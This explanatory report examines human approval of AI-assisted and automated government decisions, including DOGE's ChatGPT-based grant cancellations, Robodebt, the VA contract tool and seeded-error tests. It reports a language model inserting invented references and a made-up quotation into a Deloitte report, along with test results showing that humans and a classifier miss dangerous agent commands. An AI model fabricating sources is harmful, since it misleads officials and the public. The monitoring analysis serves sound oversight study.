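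McMahon gives ChatGPT a larger role and counts its answers among the means DOGE used to choose which grants to cancel. Those answers may well have decided the outcome for some projects that the staff had cleared. But so few grants escaped cancellation that ChatGPT probably served mainly to supply a reason for each one cancelled.

### The acting chair's sign-off

The list that reached McDonald had a column headed "DEI Rationale". Nobody told him that ChatGPT had written entries in it, and he later testified that he didn't consider AI a suitable tool for choosing grants to terminate. When the plaintiffs' lawyers showed him examples, he agreed that some made no sense. He said the entry on flap books "mischaracterizes the grant".

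McDonald could recognise a bad reason when he read one, but someone who thinks a colleague wrote the reasons will treat a silly one as a slip and move on. If McDonald had known that ChatGPT had produced hundreds of them from one undefined prompt, he would have had grounds to challenge the whole column.

McDonald challenged some of the proposed terminations. On 31 March, Fox had written to him that DOGE was getting "pressure from the top" and would prefer him to "remain on our side". Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied no such pressure and that the claim was a tactic to speed things up. On 1 April, McDonald wrote to Fox that where the rationale itself showed no DEI component, there was "no justification for canceling the project's funding". He gave way in the same email, writing "as you've made clear, it's your decision". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox rejected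 McDonald's recommendation.

DOGE staff drafted the termination notices, and Fox sent them from an email address outside the NEH's own system. The notices ended with "/s/ Michael McDonald", the usual form of a typed signature. McDonald hadn't typed it, and testified that "presumably the people at DOGE" had. McMahon found that his only part in sending the notices was letting DOGE use his name. On 3 April Fox told McDonald that 1,208 of 1,220 notices terminating grants to organisations had been delivered.

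The notices also explained the reasons poorly. One version cited the president's agenda and an order to shrink the federal bureaucracy, and stated that the grant "materially fails to comply" with its terms. DOGE had not checked whether grantees were complying. The letter mentioned neither DEI nor ChatGPT, so the recipient of the plastics history grant could not have learned from it who had ended the grant, how, or why.

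McDonald testified that he "was the final decider". McMahon didn't believe this, and called McDonald's name on the letters a "fig leaf". McDonald couldn't explain why DOGE had kept some grants, such as one for new entries on the Revolutionary era in an encyclopedia of Virginia, and cancelled others. Senior NEH staff had told grantees at the time that DOGE had cancelled their awards.

McDonald knew enough to disagree about particular grants and did so in writing. He lost control because he accepted that DOGE could overrule him, although on McMahon's reading of the law it had no power to do so. More time to read or better explanations from the AI would not have solved that problem. His case differs from Aghion and Tirole's model, in which approvers lose real authority because they know too little to disagree.

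McDonald could have refused to put his name on the termination letters. Fox's message suggested that DOGE would go ahead without him, and an acting official who resists the White House's cost-cutters can expect to be replaced. But if the letters had gone out in DOGE's name, the grantees would at least have known whom to sue. McDonald's email put in writing who was deciding, as a British accounting officer's request for a ministerial direction does. In Britain the papers also go to auditors and MPs, which makes ministers hesitate, but McDonald's email had no equivalent step.

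### From 27 documents to 3,700

When someone challenges a federal agency's decision in an American court, the agency normally has to produce the administrative record, meaning the documents behind the decision. The law requires the "whole record", which McMahon, following earlier cases, takes to cover everything the decision-makers considered, directly or indirectly. But the agency compiles the record itself, so it makes the first choice of what the judge will see.

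In September 2025 the government filed its record with a certificate. McMahon counts 27 documents in the record, while *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, a page in Clearinghouse's online database of lawsuits, gives the number as 23. All came from the NEH. None identified the criteria for selecting grants or the people who applied those criteria, and none mentioned keyword searches or AI.

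McMahon ruled in December that this record was incomplete. She ordered the government to add material from DOGE and other agencies, including a shared spreadsheet officials edited together during the review. Four days later, according to Clearinghouse, she allowed the plaintiffs' lawyers to question NEH officials and DOGE staff under oath, over the government's objections. In January 2026 the government produced about 3,700 more documents. It withheld 96 as legally privileged, and McMahon ordered it to hand those over too. The original record contained less than 1% of the total. McMahon concluded that the government had not searched in good faith, and that the court had received false assurances that the record was complete.

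The additional documents probably changed the result on one claim. In July 2025, before the plaintiffs had seen any of these documents, McMahon thought they had not shown that they were likely to prove DOGE had acted without authority. Nine months later she ruled in their favour on that point. The obvious difference was that she could now read the emails, though lawyers had also refined their arguments in the meantime.

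Nobody had planned these documents as an audit trail, but Fox's spreadsheet happened to keep the project descriptions and ChatGPT's answers together, so lawyers could go through them row by row. If he had typed the descriptions into a chat window and copied out only the titles of the grants to cancel, the plastics example might never have been discovered. The opinion's account of the facts identifies the tool only as ChatGPT, without a version, so an investigator couldn't reliably rerun the prompt. The spreadsheet also didn't establish who had made the decision, so the judge needed the emails and testimony to determine that.

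A ministry that chooses which logs to disclose could therefore keep excellent logs and still present a misleading record. Hash chains protect against altered entries, but the government's 27 documents may all have been genuine. The plaintiffs needed a judge who could order a wider search.

The plaintiffs also needed a claim that allowed them to question officials. The *Morgan* cases usually shield officials from questioning, and the government argued that this case should be confined to the administrative record. McMahon disagreed because the lawsuit was mainly about free speech, and such questioning is normal in free-speech cases. A taxpayer who thinks the Eastmere bypass is a waste of money has no free-speech claim and would probably have to rely on whatever documents the ministry released.

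The plaintiffs were also unusually well organised. The Modern Language Association has more than 20,000 members and the Authors Guild more than 14,000. An agency whose chair gives in to pressure to terminate a dozen small grants to scattered recipients may never face a lawsuit, and its files will contain an ordinary signature. The NEH case is good evidence of how officials can reduce a sign-off to a formality, but not of how often they do.

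### What the judge ruled

McMahon ruled against the government on three grounds. None of them depends on anybody having used AI.

The first is freedom of speech. The government may choose its own message, but McMahon held that NEH grants pay for what scholars and writers want to say, and the grant terms include disclaimers to that effect. The government therefore may not withdraw a grant because it dislikes the viewpoint. The judge treated DEI as a viewpoint and found that DOGE had cancelled grants because it believed they expressed that viewpoint. Whether DOGE was right about a particular grant made no difference. A model that found every DEI project and nothing else would have spared the plastics history, but the remaining cancellations would have been just as unlawful.

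The second ground is equal protection, the constitutional rule against unjustified discrimination. According to Clearinghouse's summary of the ruling, the terminations relied on explicit classifications by race, sex, religion, ethnicity and other characteristics, without a rational connection to a legitimate government interest. ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026) quotes the judge as saying that DOGE "blatantly used" such characteristics. ChatGPT's answers are useful evidence here because they include the reason for a classification. For a documentary about Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust, ChatGPT's rationale was that the film dealt with gender-based violence and would amplify "marginalized voices".

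The third ground is that DOGE had no authority to end the grants. Congress gave DOGE no powers over the NEH, and the president's orders left decisions to agency heads. The government's lawyers had told the Supreme Court in another case that DOGE's authority was "purely advisory". If McDonald had reviewed the list and made the decisions himself, this part of the plaintiffs' case would have been much weaker, although the two constitutional violations would have remained.

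McMahon severely criticizes the AI use, objecting to the undefined term, the cursory descriptions and an "utter lack of reasoning" in many of the answers. But she uses these points to show how DOGE made its decisions, and none of the three grounds bars agencies from using a language model to review grants.

The plaintiffs also argued that cancelling grants in bulk, without considering each one, was arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act. This was the claim that could have tested the quality of the reasoning, but McMahon didn't decide it, because recent Supreme Court orders had cast doubt on her power to hear it and the plaintiffs would have gained nothing more by winning it. The case therefore doesn't settle whether an agency with the necessary authority and no unconstitutional motive may rely on a model's one-line reasons.

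### The government's defence

The government first argued that the plaintiffs were in the wrong court, because a grant resembles a contract and claims for money under federal contracts belong in the Court of Federal Claims. Two emergency orders from the Supreme Court in 2025 supported this position. In one, Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had the deciding vote, thought that a district court probably couldn't hear a challenge to grant terminations. Judge McMahon answered that those cases rested on other laws. The plaintiffs before her relied on the Constitution and wanted her to cancel the terminations, not to order payment. The Court of Federal Claims can't hear their constitutional claims or grant that kind of order. The argument about the wrong court is probably the government's best on appeal, since it would work however badly DOGE had behaved.

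The government also defended the terminations as a lawful way to carry out the president's orders and cut spending. This argument has some force, because voters elect presidents partly to change what the government pays for, and agencies would be hard to redirect if every grant had to continue to the end of its term. But Congress had told the NEH to support work on minority and tribal cultures, among others, and McMahon held that a president can't cancel such an instruction by executive order.

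Its third argument was that McDonald had made the decisions and DOGE had only advised him, but McDonald's email was the best evidence against this.

Finally, the government suggested that if anyone had classified grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. The facts don't support this, because Fox wrote the question and decided what to do with the answers. He had also searched for "gay" and "tribal" without ChatGPT, and NEH staff had rated grants for their connection with DEI before he arrived. If the government's argument worked, an official could escape responsibility for almost any motive by asking a chatbot to put it into words. Green warned that agencies would blame their human overseers when an algorithm failed, whereas here the government tried to blame the algorithm for a choice its own staff had made.

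### The appeal

McMahon ordered the government to rescind the terminations and barred it from giving the money to anyone else. The government appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit on 6 July 2026, and the Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in late August. The Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group, says on its page *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* that the appeals court is considering whether the terminations violated equal protection.

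The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the plaintiffs, has a separate appeal before the same court. The council appealed in August 2025, after McMahon had dismissed some of its claims, according to Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. According to ACLS's *federal judge rules to restore national endowment of the arts funding*, the appeal concerns the closure of NEH offices and programmes, so it could succeed or fail without affecting the cancelled grants.

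The Second Circuit could agree with the government about jurisdiction and overturn the judgment without disputing the facts. The grantees might then have to start again in another court, but McDonald's email and Fox's spreadsheet would still exist.

Even a final victory would come late for some grantees. Elizabeth Kadetsky, a professor of English, had a $60,000 grant for a book about a 1962 temple theft, and says the NEH required her to take a year's leave to write it. The grant was to run from 1 May 2025 to 30 April 2026. An order in the summer of 2025 suspended the terminations but didn't require the government to pay anyone. McMahon gave her final ruling on 7 May 2026, a week after Kadetsky's grant would have ended.

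## What inquiries and audits found in other cases

The humanities grantees learned through a lawsuit how the government had ended their grants. In other cases an official inquiry, an auditor or a reporter had to work out who signed, what they knew and what anyone wrote down. In the two best-documented failures, a British rail contract and an Australian welfare scheme, the senior approvers lacked a fact that officials below them already had, and further approvals didn't reveal it. Such cases can't show how often sign-off fails, because governments hold inquiries after disasters, not after a committee sends back a bad forecast.

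### The West Coast rail franchise

In August 2012 Britain's transport department announced that First Group had won the contract to run trains on the West Coast main line for more than 13 years. Seven weeks later it cancelled the award because officials had made mistakes in working out how much money the bidders' parent companies should put at risk. The officials had relied on a model that few of them understood, although nobody had used AI.

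A company that runs a rail franchise usually has little money of its own and can collapse if passenger numbers are lower than expected. The department could therefore require the parent company to promise a loan, which would be larger for a riskier bid. In February 2012 it told bidders that it would run each bid through a model of 500 economic scenarios and raise the loan until the risk of default was acceptable. Internally, officials had settled on a limit of 4.4%, or 22 of the 500 scenarios. They didn't show bidders the model, which they had built for another purpose and thought bidders might challenge.

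According to the Department for Transport's *Report of the Laidlaw Inquiry* (2012), 14 officials met on 27 June to set the loans, and none of them mentioned the February guidance. Someone advised them that they could use their own judgement, but that adviser hadn't considered the guidance either. The officials settled on £190 million for First and £40 million for Virgin, which already ran the line. Under the model, with the adjustments that the department's technical advisers recommended, Virgin would not have needed a loan.

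This decision overrode the model, and some of the reasons for it were sensible. The two bids looked about equally risky for the first ten years, so it seemed odd to demand a large loan from one company and none from the other. But the department had promised to follow the model, and by departing from it the committee treated the bidders inconsistently. The loan figures were also nearly 50% too low, because the model gave its answers in 2010 prices and officials read them as if they already included future inflation. The committee did not notice this error when it overrode the model.

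Officials circulated short draft minutes of the meeting, then replaced them with shorter final ones. When the inquiry team interviewed all 14 people a few months later, their accounts conflicted, even about whether the committee or its chair had made the decision.

A lawyer from the department's outside law firm did notice the problem within days. Suspecting that the committee had departed from the guidance, the lawyer sent a copy to the project leader and spoke to the department's own lawyers. Nobody seems to have formally passed the concern upwards. The in-house lawyers remembered the warning as fairly low-key, which is plausible because a remark at the end of a training day seems much more important after the contract has collapsed.

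The senior approvers then received inaccurate papers. In late July the committee that had set the loans received a paper saying that First's loan reflected "the view taken by the Department following the risk adjustments", which hinted that somebody had used judgement. The paper for the department's investment board removed that hint by shortening the phrase to "the risk adjustments". On 31 July the board rightly asked for more information before deciding. The new paper wrongly stated that the loan came from the 500 scenarios, and the board approved the award two days later. Some of the officials at the board's meetings had also attended the June meeting.

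A Treasury minister then agreed, and the rail minister approved the award. *DfT's reputation damaged by a calamitous West Coast story* (Forster, 2012) names the rail minister as Theresa Villiers. These approvers depended on one account of the loan, like three reviewers who all read the same AI summary, so the extra signatures gave almost no extra protection.

Virgin had been complaining since July, and its founder, Richard Branson, asked the prime minister for an audit the day before the announcement. Officials reviewed a critical report from Virgin's advisers and told the minister that it raised no significant new issues. Virgin then sued. According to the National Audit Office's *Lessons from cancelling the InterCity West Coast franchise competition* (2012), the department found the errors while preparing its defence. By December the competition, the legal preparations and the reviews had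 cost an estimated £8.9 million.

The auditors concluded that management "took too much comfort" from reviews that were limited in scope and often relied on the department to point out its own problems. They also found that no one had done extra checks on the model when officials began using it to set loans.

Laidlaw saw no evidence of deliberate bias against Virgin, but his inquiry had limits. He sat on the department's board, could not compel anyone to produce documents and didn't get a full search of emails. The department also told his team not to ask officials about personal blame, because it was running separate staff investigations.

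### The Macpherson review and what came of it

The heads of the civil service responded by asking Nick Macpherson, the Treasury's top official, to examine how departments checked their models. HM Treasury's *Review of quality assurance of Government analytical models* (2013) recommended that every critical model have one named senior owner, whereas no single senior person had overseen the West Coast competition. Officials who used a critical model's results in an important submission were to summarise the checks and confirm that the owner was satisfied with them.

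Macpherson's team also looked at office culture. Several organisations told it that analysts must be able to say no when they have too little time or data, or when somebody relies on a result more than the evidence justifies. One department held regular meetings where each modeller had to present and explain an error. Such meetings take little effort and make errors less embarrassing to report, and they might have helped the West Coast project team.

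The review led to the first edition of the AQuA Book, which the Treasury published in 2015. It required the owner of a critical model to sign the model off as fit for purpose before anyone used it.

Nine years after the review, the National Audit Office's *Financial modelling in government* (2022) found that departments had written guidance, set up checking procedures and listed 962 business-critical models on their registers. But they used at least six definitions of "business-critical", and the auditors found no single body responsible for making sure that departments followed the guidance. The public could find no information about 45 of the 75 models the auditors sampled.

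The auditors studied 12 models closely, in four departments. A second analyst had often reviewed the work, but the reviewer was usually from the same team, and it wasn't always clear who was responsible for what. Twelve models are too few to estimate rates across the whole government, but a busy department would be expected to choose a reviewer from the same team.

An audit of a department's 2020–21 accounts found errors of £800 million and £45 million in two financial models. No one had independently checked either model before the audit. The department corrected the figures before it published its accounts.

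### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people who had received welfare benefits. It used a simple automated calculation instead of AI. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered a whole year, so the government's computers divided the annual income by 26. Suppose somebody earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits. The calculation assigned A$1,000 to every fortnight, including those without work, so the person appeared to have hidden income. Anyone who couldn't show otherwise got a demand for repayment.

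The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) traces the approvals. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, allowed officials to develop the idea on 20 February 2015. A cabinet committee approved it on 25 March as one of 51 budget proposals from his portfolio. The proposal left out both the use of averaging and the Department of Social Services' advice that averaging was unlawful, so a cabinet minister could have read all of it without learning of either.

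The scheme came from the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits. The commission found that Mark Withnell, a senior official there, intentionally misled colleagues in Social Services while the two departments prepared the proposal. Social Services, which had spotted the legal problem and should have acted as a check, therefore also received false information.

Public criticism grew in late 2016, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law, but the commission found that Serena Wilson of Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The scheme resumed and ran until shortly after September 2019, when the government's Solicitor-General advised that parts of the averaging process did not comply with the law. For more than two years, officials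 could answer critics by citing an independent review that had cleared them. The Ombudsman was independent of the departments but still depended on them for information, as did the judge in the humanities case when the government first handed over only a few documents.

A royal commission later examined the scheme and referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. In March 2026 the anti-corruption commission found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four, including Morrison, had not. It didn't refer anyone for prosecution, because a criminal court could not use key admissions from its investigation.

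In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) welcomed the result as clearing him of the allegation that he had misled cabinet. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* reports his argument that ministers must be able to trust what their officials tell them. This is reasonable, since no minister can recheck 51 proposals. But if ministers may rely on what they are told, their signatures don't protect against a misleading paper, so approvers need to see some of the evidence themselves.

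Several of the 57 recommendations from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) concern written records. The Commission recommended that every new budget proposal state whether the law has to change first and include any legal advice on this. Departments should record where their assumptions came from and give that record to the finance department. If officials decide not to finalise draft legal advice, they should write down why. The Ombudsman should log communications with the department under investigation, so that it is harder to dispute later what officials said. According to the anti-corruption commission, the government has since carried out the recommendations on the budget process and on dealing with the Ombudsman.

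These changes suit AI-assisted work too. A one-page legal opinion would have been enough to stop Robodebt, and it is much easier for a cabinet minister to understand than a computer system. In a transport ministry, the equivalent might be the assurer's own note, attached in full to the committee's papers.

### Contracts at Veterans Affairs

In March 2025 Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer working for DOGE, wrote an AI tool to find contracts that the US Department of Veterans Affairs could do without. The department provides health care and benefits to former members of the armed forces. Lavingia had no experience of health care or government, and he wrote the tool on his second day in the job.

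ProPublica (2025) obtained the tool's code and the list of contracts it flagged. The tool gave a language model roughly the first 2,500 words of each contract and labelled the contracts it classed as inessential "MUNCHABLE". The prompt included an instruction to spare direct patient care but no explanation of how the department worked or which contracts the law required. The model flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It valued over a thousand at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000.

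ProPublica found that at least two dozen flagged contracts had been cancelled. One was for maintaining a gene sequencing device that researchers used to develop cancer treatments. Another was for analysing blood samples for a research project.

The department says that people made the decisions. Its press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, said that employees, including contracting experts and senior staff, reviewed each contract several times before the department cancelled or reduced it. Lavingia told the reporters, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." He also said that nobody cancelled a contract without human review and that staff corrected the wrong values.

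The numbers give this account some support. Officials said they had ended nearly 600 contracts. Even if all of them came from Lavingia's list, the department had so far kept at least two-thirds of the contracts on it. DOGE cancelled a far larger share of the humanities grants.

Other evidence points to rushed reviews. Staff told ProPublica that earlier in the year, before Lavingia arrived, they sometimes had only a few hours to defend a contract. An internal email from that period limited the justification to one sentence of no more than 255 characters. Many employees said they couldn't see who made the final decision.

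Lavingia blamed the 30-day deadline that a presidential order had set for agencies to review their contracts, which he called impossible to meet without code. But the department had about 76,000 contracts and nearly 500,000 employees. At an hour per contract, about 450 people could have read them all in a month. It would have been hard to find that many people who understood contracts, but not obviously harder than repairing the damage from a bad cancellation.

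Lavingia published a version of the code, so anyone can read what he asked the model, but the public knows much less about the decisions that followed. ProPublica later reported that Democrats on the Senate's veterans committee had counted 655 cancelled contracts, dozens more than the department had disclosed, and found significant errors in its lists. ProPublica also reported that two senators had asked the department's inspector general to investigate. Without a record of who reviewed each contract and why they cancelled it, the department can't prove that its reviews were as careful as it says.

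### When a department buys the analysis

Veterans Affairs had its own staff to check the tool's output, but a department that buys a finished report may not know that AI was used to produce it. In July 2025 Australia's employment department published a review of the computer system that penalises jobseekers who fail to meet their obligations. It had agreed to pay the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 for the report.

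Chris Rudge, who researches welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report attributed to a colleague a book he had never heard of, and which didn't exist. The report also contained other invented references and a made-up quotation from a Robodebt judgment. In October the department published a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used a language model. Deloitte agreed to give up its final payment. The department said the report's recommendations hadn't changed.

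That is only partly reassuring. The recommendations needed to be reconsidered if they depended on the false references, and the references were unnecessary if they didn't. In either case, reviewers at a large consultancy and officials who had paid for an independent opinion had let the report through. Each side had a reason to assume that the other had checked it, much like the free-riding members of a committee.

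Checking references is easy. If one in ten is invented, an official who looks up 30 at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one fake. Under British rules, a department stays accountable for analysis it buys, so officials have a reason to spend an afternoon on this. They could also require suppliers to disclose their use of AI and hand over prompts and outputs with the report, so that the audit trail includes the supplier's work.

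### What auditors find across many systems

Audits that cover many systems depend less on scandals, although a scandal often prompts them. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit tested nine algorithms used by Dutch government bodies, and only three met all its basic requirements. Problems with the other six included weak control over their performance, possible bias and poor data security. The court chose which algorithms to test, so two-thirds isn't an estimate of the failure rate across the whole government.

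In a wider review in 2024, the court counted 433 AI systems at 70 public bodies. The bodies had not assessed the risks of more than half of these systems, so they didn't know which ones were harmless. Only about 5% of the 433 systems appeared in the government's public register.

British and American auditors have also found incomplete lists of the AI that governments use. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that the British government's public register of algorithms had only 33 entries. In 2023 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found missing or inaccurate data in the AI inventories of 15 of 20 agencies. The GAO reported in 2025 that uses of generative AI at 11 agencies had risen from 32 to 282 in a year. An agency that can't keep a list of its AI uses will struggle to find an approver for each one.

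American agencies also have to publish plans for complying with M-25-21, the White House budget office's memo on AI. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) compared four of these plans. Homeland Security has a detailed procedure for waiving the safeguards on high-impact AI, but its entry for existing waivers is "undisclosed". So is the General Services Administration's, the agency that runs much of the government's shared technology. The Department of Labor and a small agency that supervises offenders expected to grant no waivers, and the small agency was still writing its procedure.

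An agency may expect zero waivers because it follows every rule, because its officials classify few systems as high-impact, or because it has no procedure for noticing missing safeguards. The plans describe what agencies intend to do, so they don't show which explanation is right.

Langevin also cites a 2023 study of earlier federal AI rules. The study could verify fewer than 40% of the actions the rules required, and it found that nearly half of agencies had published no inventory even though they demonstrably used machine learning. Some agencies may have done the work without publishing evidence of it, but publishing the inventory was itself one of the requirements.

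### Two checks that left a record

West Midlands Police in England has sent its data projects to an independent ethics committee since 2019. The committee's outside members can advise the force to go ahead with a project, change it, supply more information or drop it, but the chief constable decides. Unlike most such bodies, the committee publishes its papers and minutes.

One project was a tool to predict who would commit a first serious offence with a gun or knife. Its developers initially reported accuracy of up to 75%, then found a coding error and corrected the figure to below 20%. They reported this to the committee in 2020, and the force didn't put the tool into use. The developers had found the error themselves, but having to explain it to outsiders in a public document made it much harder to ignore.

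It is difficult to say how often the committee's advice changes anything. Counting its requests for changes would show how often members objected, but the force may have ignored some requests and would have made other changes anyway. Informal influence is even harder to count, because officers who expect questions about bias may fix a problem before the meeting or not propose the tool at all.

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to decide which welfare applications to investigate more closely. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw described the project in 2025. City staff tested an early version, found that it wrongly flagged migrants more often than others, and adjusted it. A council of benefit recipients and their advocates still objected to the idea itself, but the city went ahead with a trial on real applications in 2023.

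In the trial, the model was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation, and it now wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. The city abandoned it after spending about €500,000. The advisory council had been right to doubt the tool, but its objection hadn't prevented the trial. The results ended it because the city had a baseline to compare them with and a politician was willing to give up an expensive project.

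Outsiders know these details because Amsterdam let journalists examine the model and its data. A finance ministry has little reason to give outsiders similar access to a forecasting tool that it tested, found unreliable and quietly dropped.

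## What approval and override rates can and cannot show

Inquiries and lawsuits examine a few decisions in detail, whereas approval and override rates cover thousands of ordinary ones. An approval rate is the share of proposals that approvers accept, and an override rate is the share of the AI's recommendations that people override. Both are easy to calculate from a log, but neither shows how many of the accepted proposals were flawed.

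### Two ministries with the same approval rate

Suppose two transport ministries each approve 98 of 100 appraisals. Ministry A received 2 flawed appraisals, and its committee stopped both. Ministry B received 20 flawed appraisals, and its committee stopped only 2. A third ministry, C, also received 20 flawed appraisals among its 100, and its committee rejected 20 appraisals at random.

| | Ministry A | Ministry B | Ministry C (on average) |
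|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 98% | 98% | 80% |
| Flawed appraisals submitted | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Flawed appraisals stopped | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Flawed appraisals approved | 0 | 18 | 16 |
| Sound appraisals rejected | 0 | 0 | 16 |

A reader who saw only the approval rates would think that A and B were equally careful and that C was the strictest. The rates mislead because they combine three unknown numbers:

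rejection rate = f × d + (1 − f) × a

A committee's approval rate depends on f, the share of appraisals that are flawed; d, the detection rate, or share of flawed appraisals that the committee rejects; and a, the share of sound appraisals that it rejects by mistake. A high approval rate can therefore result from good proposals or from poor checking.

The rate becomes more useful if the ministry can estimate f another way, such as by having auditors examine a sample. A committee that rejects 2% of appraisals when 20% are flawed is catching at most a tenth of the flawed ones. Ministry A's perfect record is still weak evidence, because a committee that notices only half of all flaws would catch two out of two a quarter of the time.

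### Humanities grants before 2025

Adam Wolfson of the US humanities endowment testified that its chairs had accepted the advisory council's recommendations "more than 90 percent of the time", an estimate McMahon quotes in the ruling on the cancelled grants. Wolfson attributed this to the chairs' trust in the peer review, and after so many earlier checks, few bad recommendations should have been left to reject. The approval rate therefore doesn't show whether the chairs read the files, since they could have agreed with the council this often either way.

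A count of signatures can miss disagreement. The termination letters for the April 2025 cancellations all carried the acting chair's name, so a count would have shown complete agreement, but he had told DOGE in writing that some of the cancellations had no justification.

### Polish job centres

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three groups using a scoring system that followed fixed rules, not machine learning. People in Group 2 could apply for the widest range of help. Group 3 contained about a third of the unemployed and was in practice shut out of most programmes. The software took eight answers from a person's registration, and a counsellor entered another 16 during an interview. The software then added up the points and proposed a group, which the counsellor could change.

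*Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska) cites labour ministry figures showing that counsellors changed the group an unemployed person was assigned to in only 0.58% of cases. Other data show a higher share, but still below 4%. Nearly half of the counsellors (49.3%) had made a change at least once, so many of them knew how. But with 234 unemployed people per counsellor in 2014, a rate of 0.58% means a counsellor would change the result for only one or two of them.

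Disagreeing with the computer took more effort than agreeing with it, because a counsellor who changed the group it had chosen was supposed to type in a reason. A message also warned that the system registered every change. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, staff made few changes mainly because they lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, but they also feared trouble with supervisors if somebody later questioned a change. Logging overrides can therefore reduce their number, but it needn't eliminate the useful ones. The child welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, also requires written reasons, plus a supervisor's approval, and Green cites an evaluation which found that its staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

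Polish job centres accepted almost all the results of their profiling tool. Yet in an official evaluation, 44% of the centres said profiling was useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. Accepting a result didn't mean that staff thought it was right.

Counsellors also influenced the results before the computer calculated them. The list of 22 reasons why somebody might struggle to find work didn't include homelessness. One counsellor ticked "too much competition" for homeless people if their main problem was having no address. Other staff made sure homeless people ended up in the third group, whatever their score. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) calls these practices "working around" the system without openly correcting it. If a counsellor chose answers that produced the desired group, the log showed no override, even though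 a person had effectively made the decision.

An economist in the transport ministry could reword a prompt until the AI recommended the bypass. The ministry would record an override rate of zero and might conclude that its economists were too deferential to the AI, even though one of them had controlled the result.

The override rate played little part in the end of the Polish scheme. Campaigners had gone to court to get the scoring rules published, and the state audit office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska) explains that women automatically received an extra point, which counted as lower employability. In 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament, not the government, should have specified what personal data the system could use. The government withdrew the scheme in 2019.

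### Programmers who approve an AI agent's actions

More recent figures come from programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the AI company's coding agent's requests for permission to take an action, such as running a command. The company believes most requests are for safe, routine commands, so 97% could be close to the correct approval rate.

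The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. They may read plans more closely because they see fewer of them, or because plans are easier to judge than lines of code. But users may also reject a good plan because they changed their minds about what to build, so the 39% doesn't show that they are better at finding mistakes in plans.

To find out whether people were reading the requests, the company ran a seeded error test with 1,053 paid testers. During each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The approval rate alone could not have shown this, because it would have been high even if the testers had noticed every dangerous command.

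An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People caught only 6 of the 116 it missed, so requiring both approvals would have raised the detection rate by only about half a percentage point. If human and machine errors had been independent, people would have caught about 16.

Anthropic used these results to argue for its own product, which replaces most permission requests with the classifier. Its account of the experiment omits how many safe commands the classifier blocked by mistake. The testers also had less to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. Still, a detection rate of 13.6% is so low that even a much more careful group could miss most dangerous commands.

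The 97% approval rate also leaves out actions the agent took without asking permission. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about certain commands. A ministry's approval rate would have the same gap if its committee cleared small road schemes in bulk and counted only the large ones. Any published approval rate should be accompanied by the number of decisions that bypassed the approver.

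### How to run a seeded error test

The transport ministry could test its committee by planting 20 errors in the appraisals it reviews. If the committee catches each error with probability d, and the errors are independent, the probability of missing all 20 is (1 − d)²⁰. This equals 5% when

d = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

If the committee misses all 20 planted errors, the ministry can be 95% confident that its detection rate for such errors is below about 14%. With only five planted errors, all missed, the limit would be 45%, too high to be much use. With 60, it would be about 5%. A mixed result is less precise. If the committee catches 10 of the 20, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%.

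The test can also give a rough estimate of how many real errors the committee missed. Suppose the committee catches 5 of the 20 planted errors and also finds 3 real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the committee found about a quarter of them, so there were about 12 real errors and about 9 are still in the approved appraisals. Software testers have used this method since the 1970s.

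The estimate depends on which errors the ministry plants. If it plants sums that don't add up, it will learn whether members check sums, but not whether they would notice that a bus lane was missing from the options. It should remove a sensible option from some appraisals, use the wrong road's traffic forecast in others and count a benefit twice in a few more. It should also include appraisals that experts have judged sound, so that it can count how many the committee rejects.

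Someone outside the committee has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove those errors before any money goes out. The national audit office could keep the list, which would also stop the ministry from leaving out embarrassing results.

### What airports learned from planted threats

Airports have run seeded tests for decades. Threat image projection software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag and alerts the screener if they miss it. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, concluded that airports need to combine many results before judging an individual screener, and to use a large, representative collection of images. Some threats are much harder to see than others because of their angle or the clutter in the bag.

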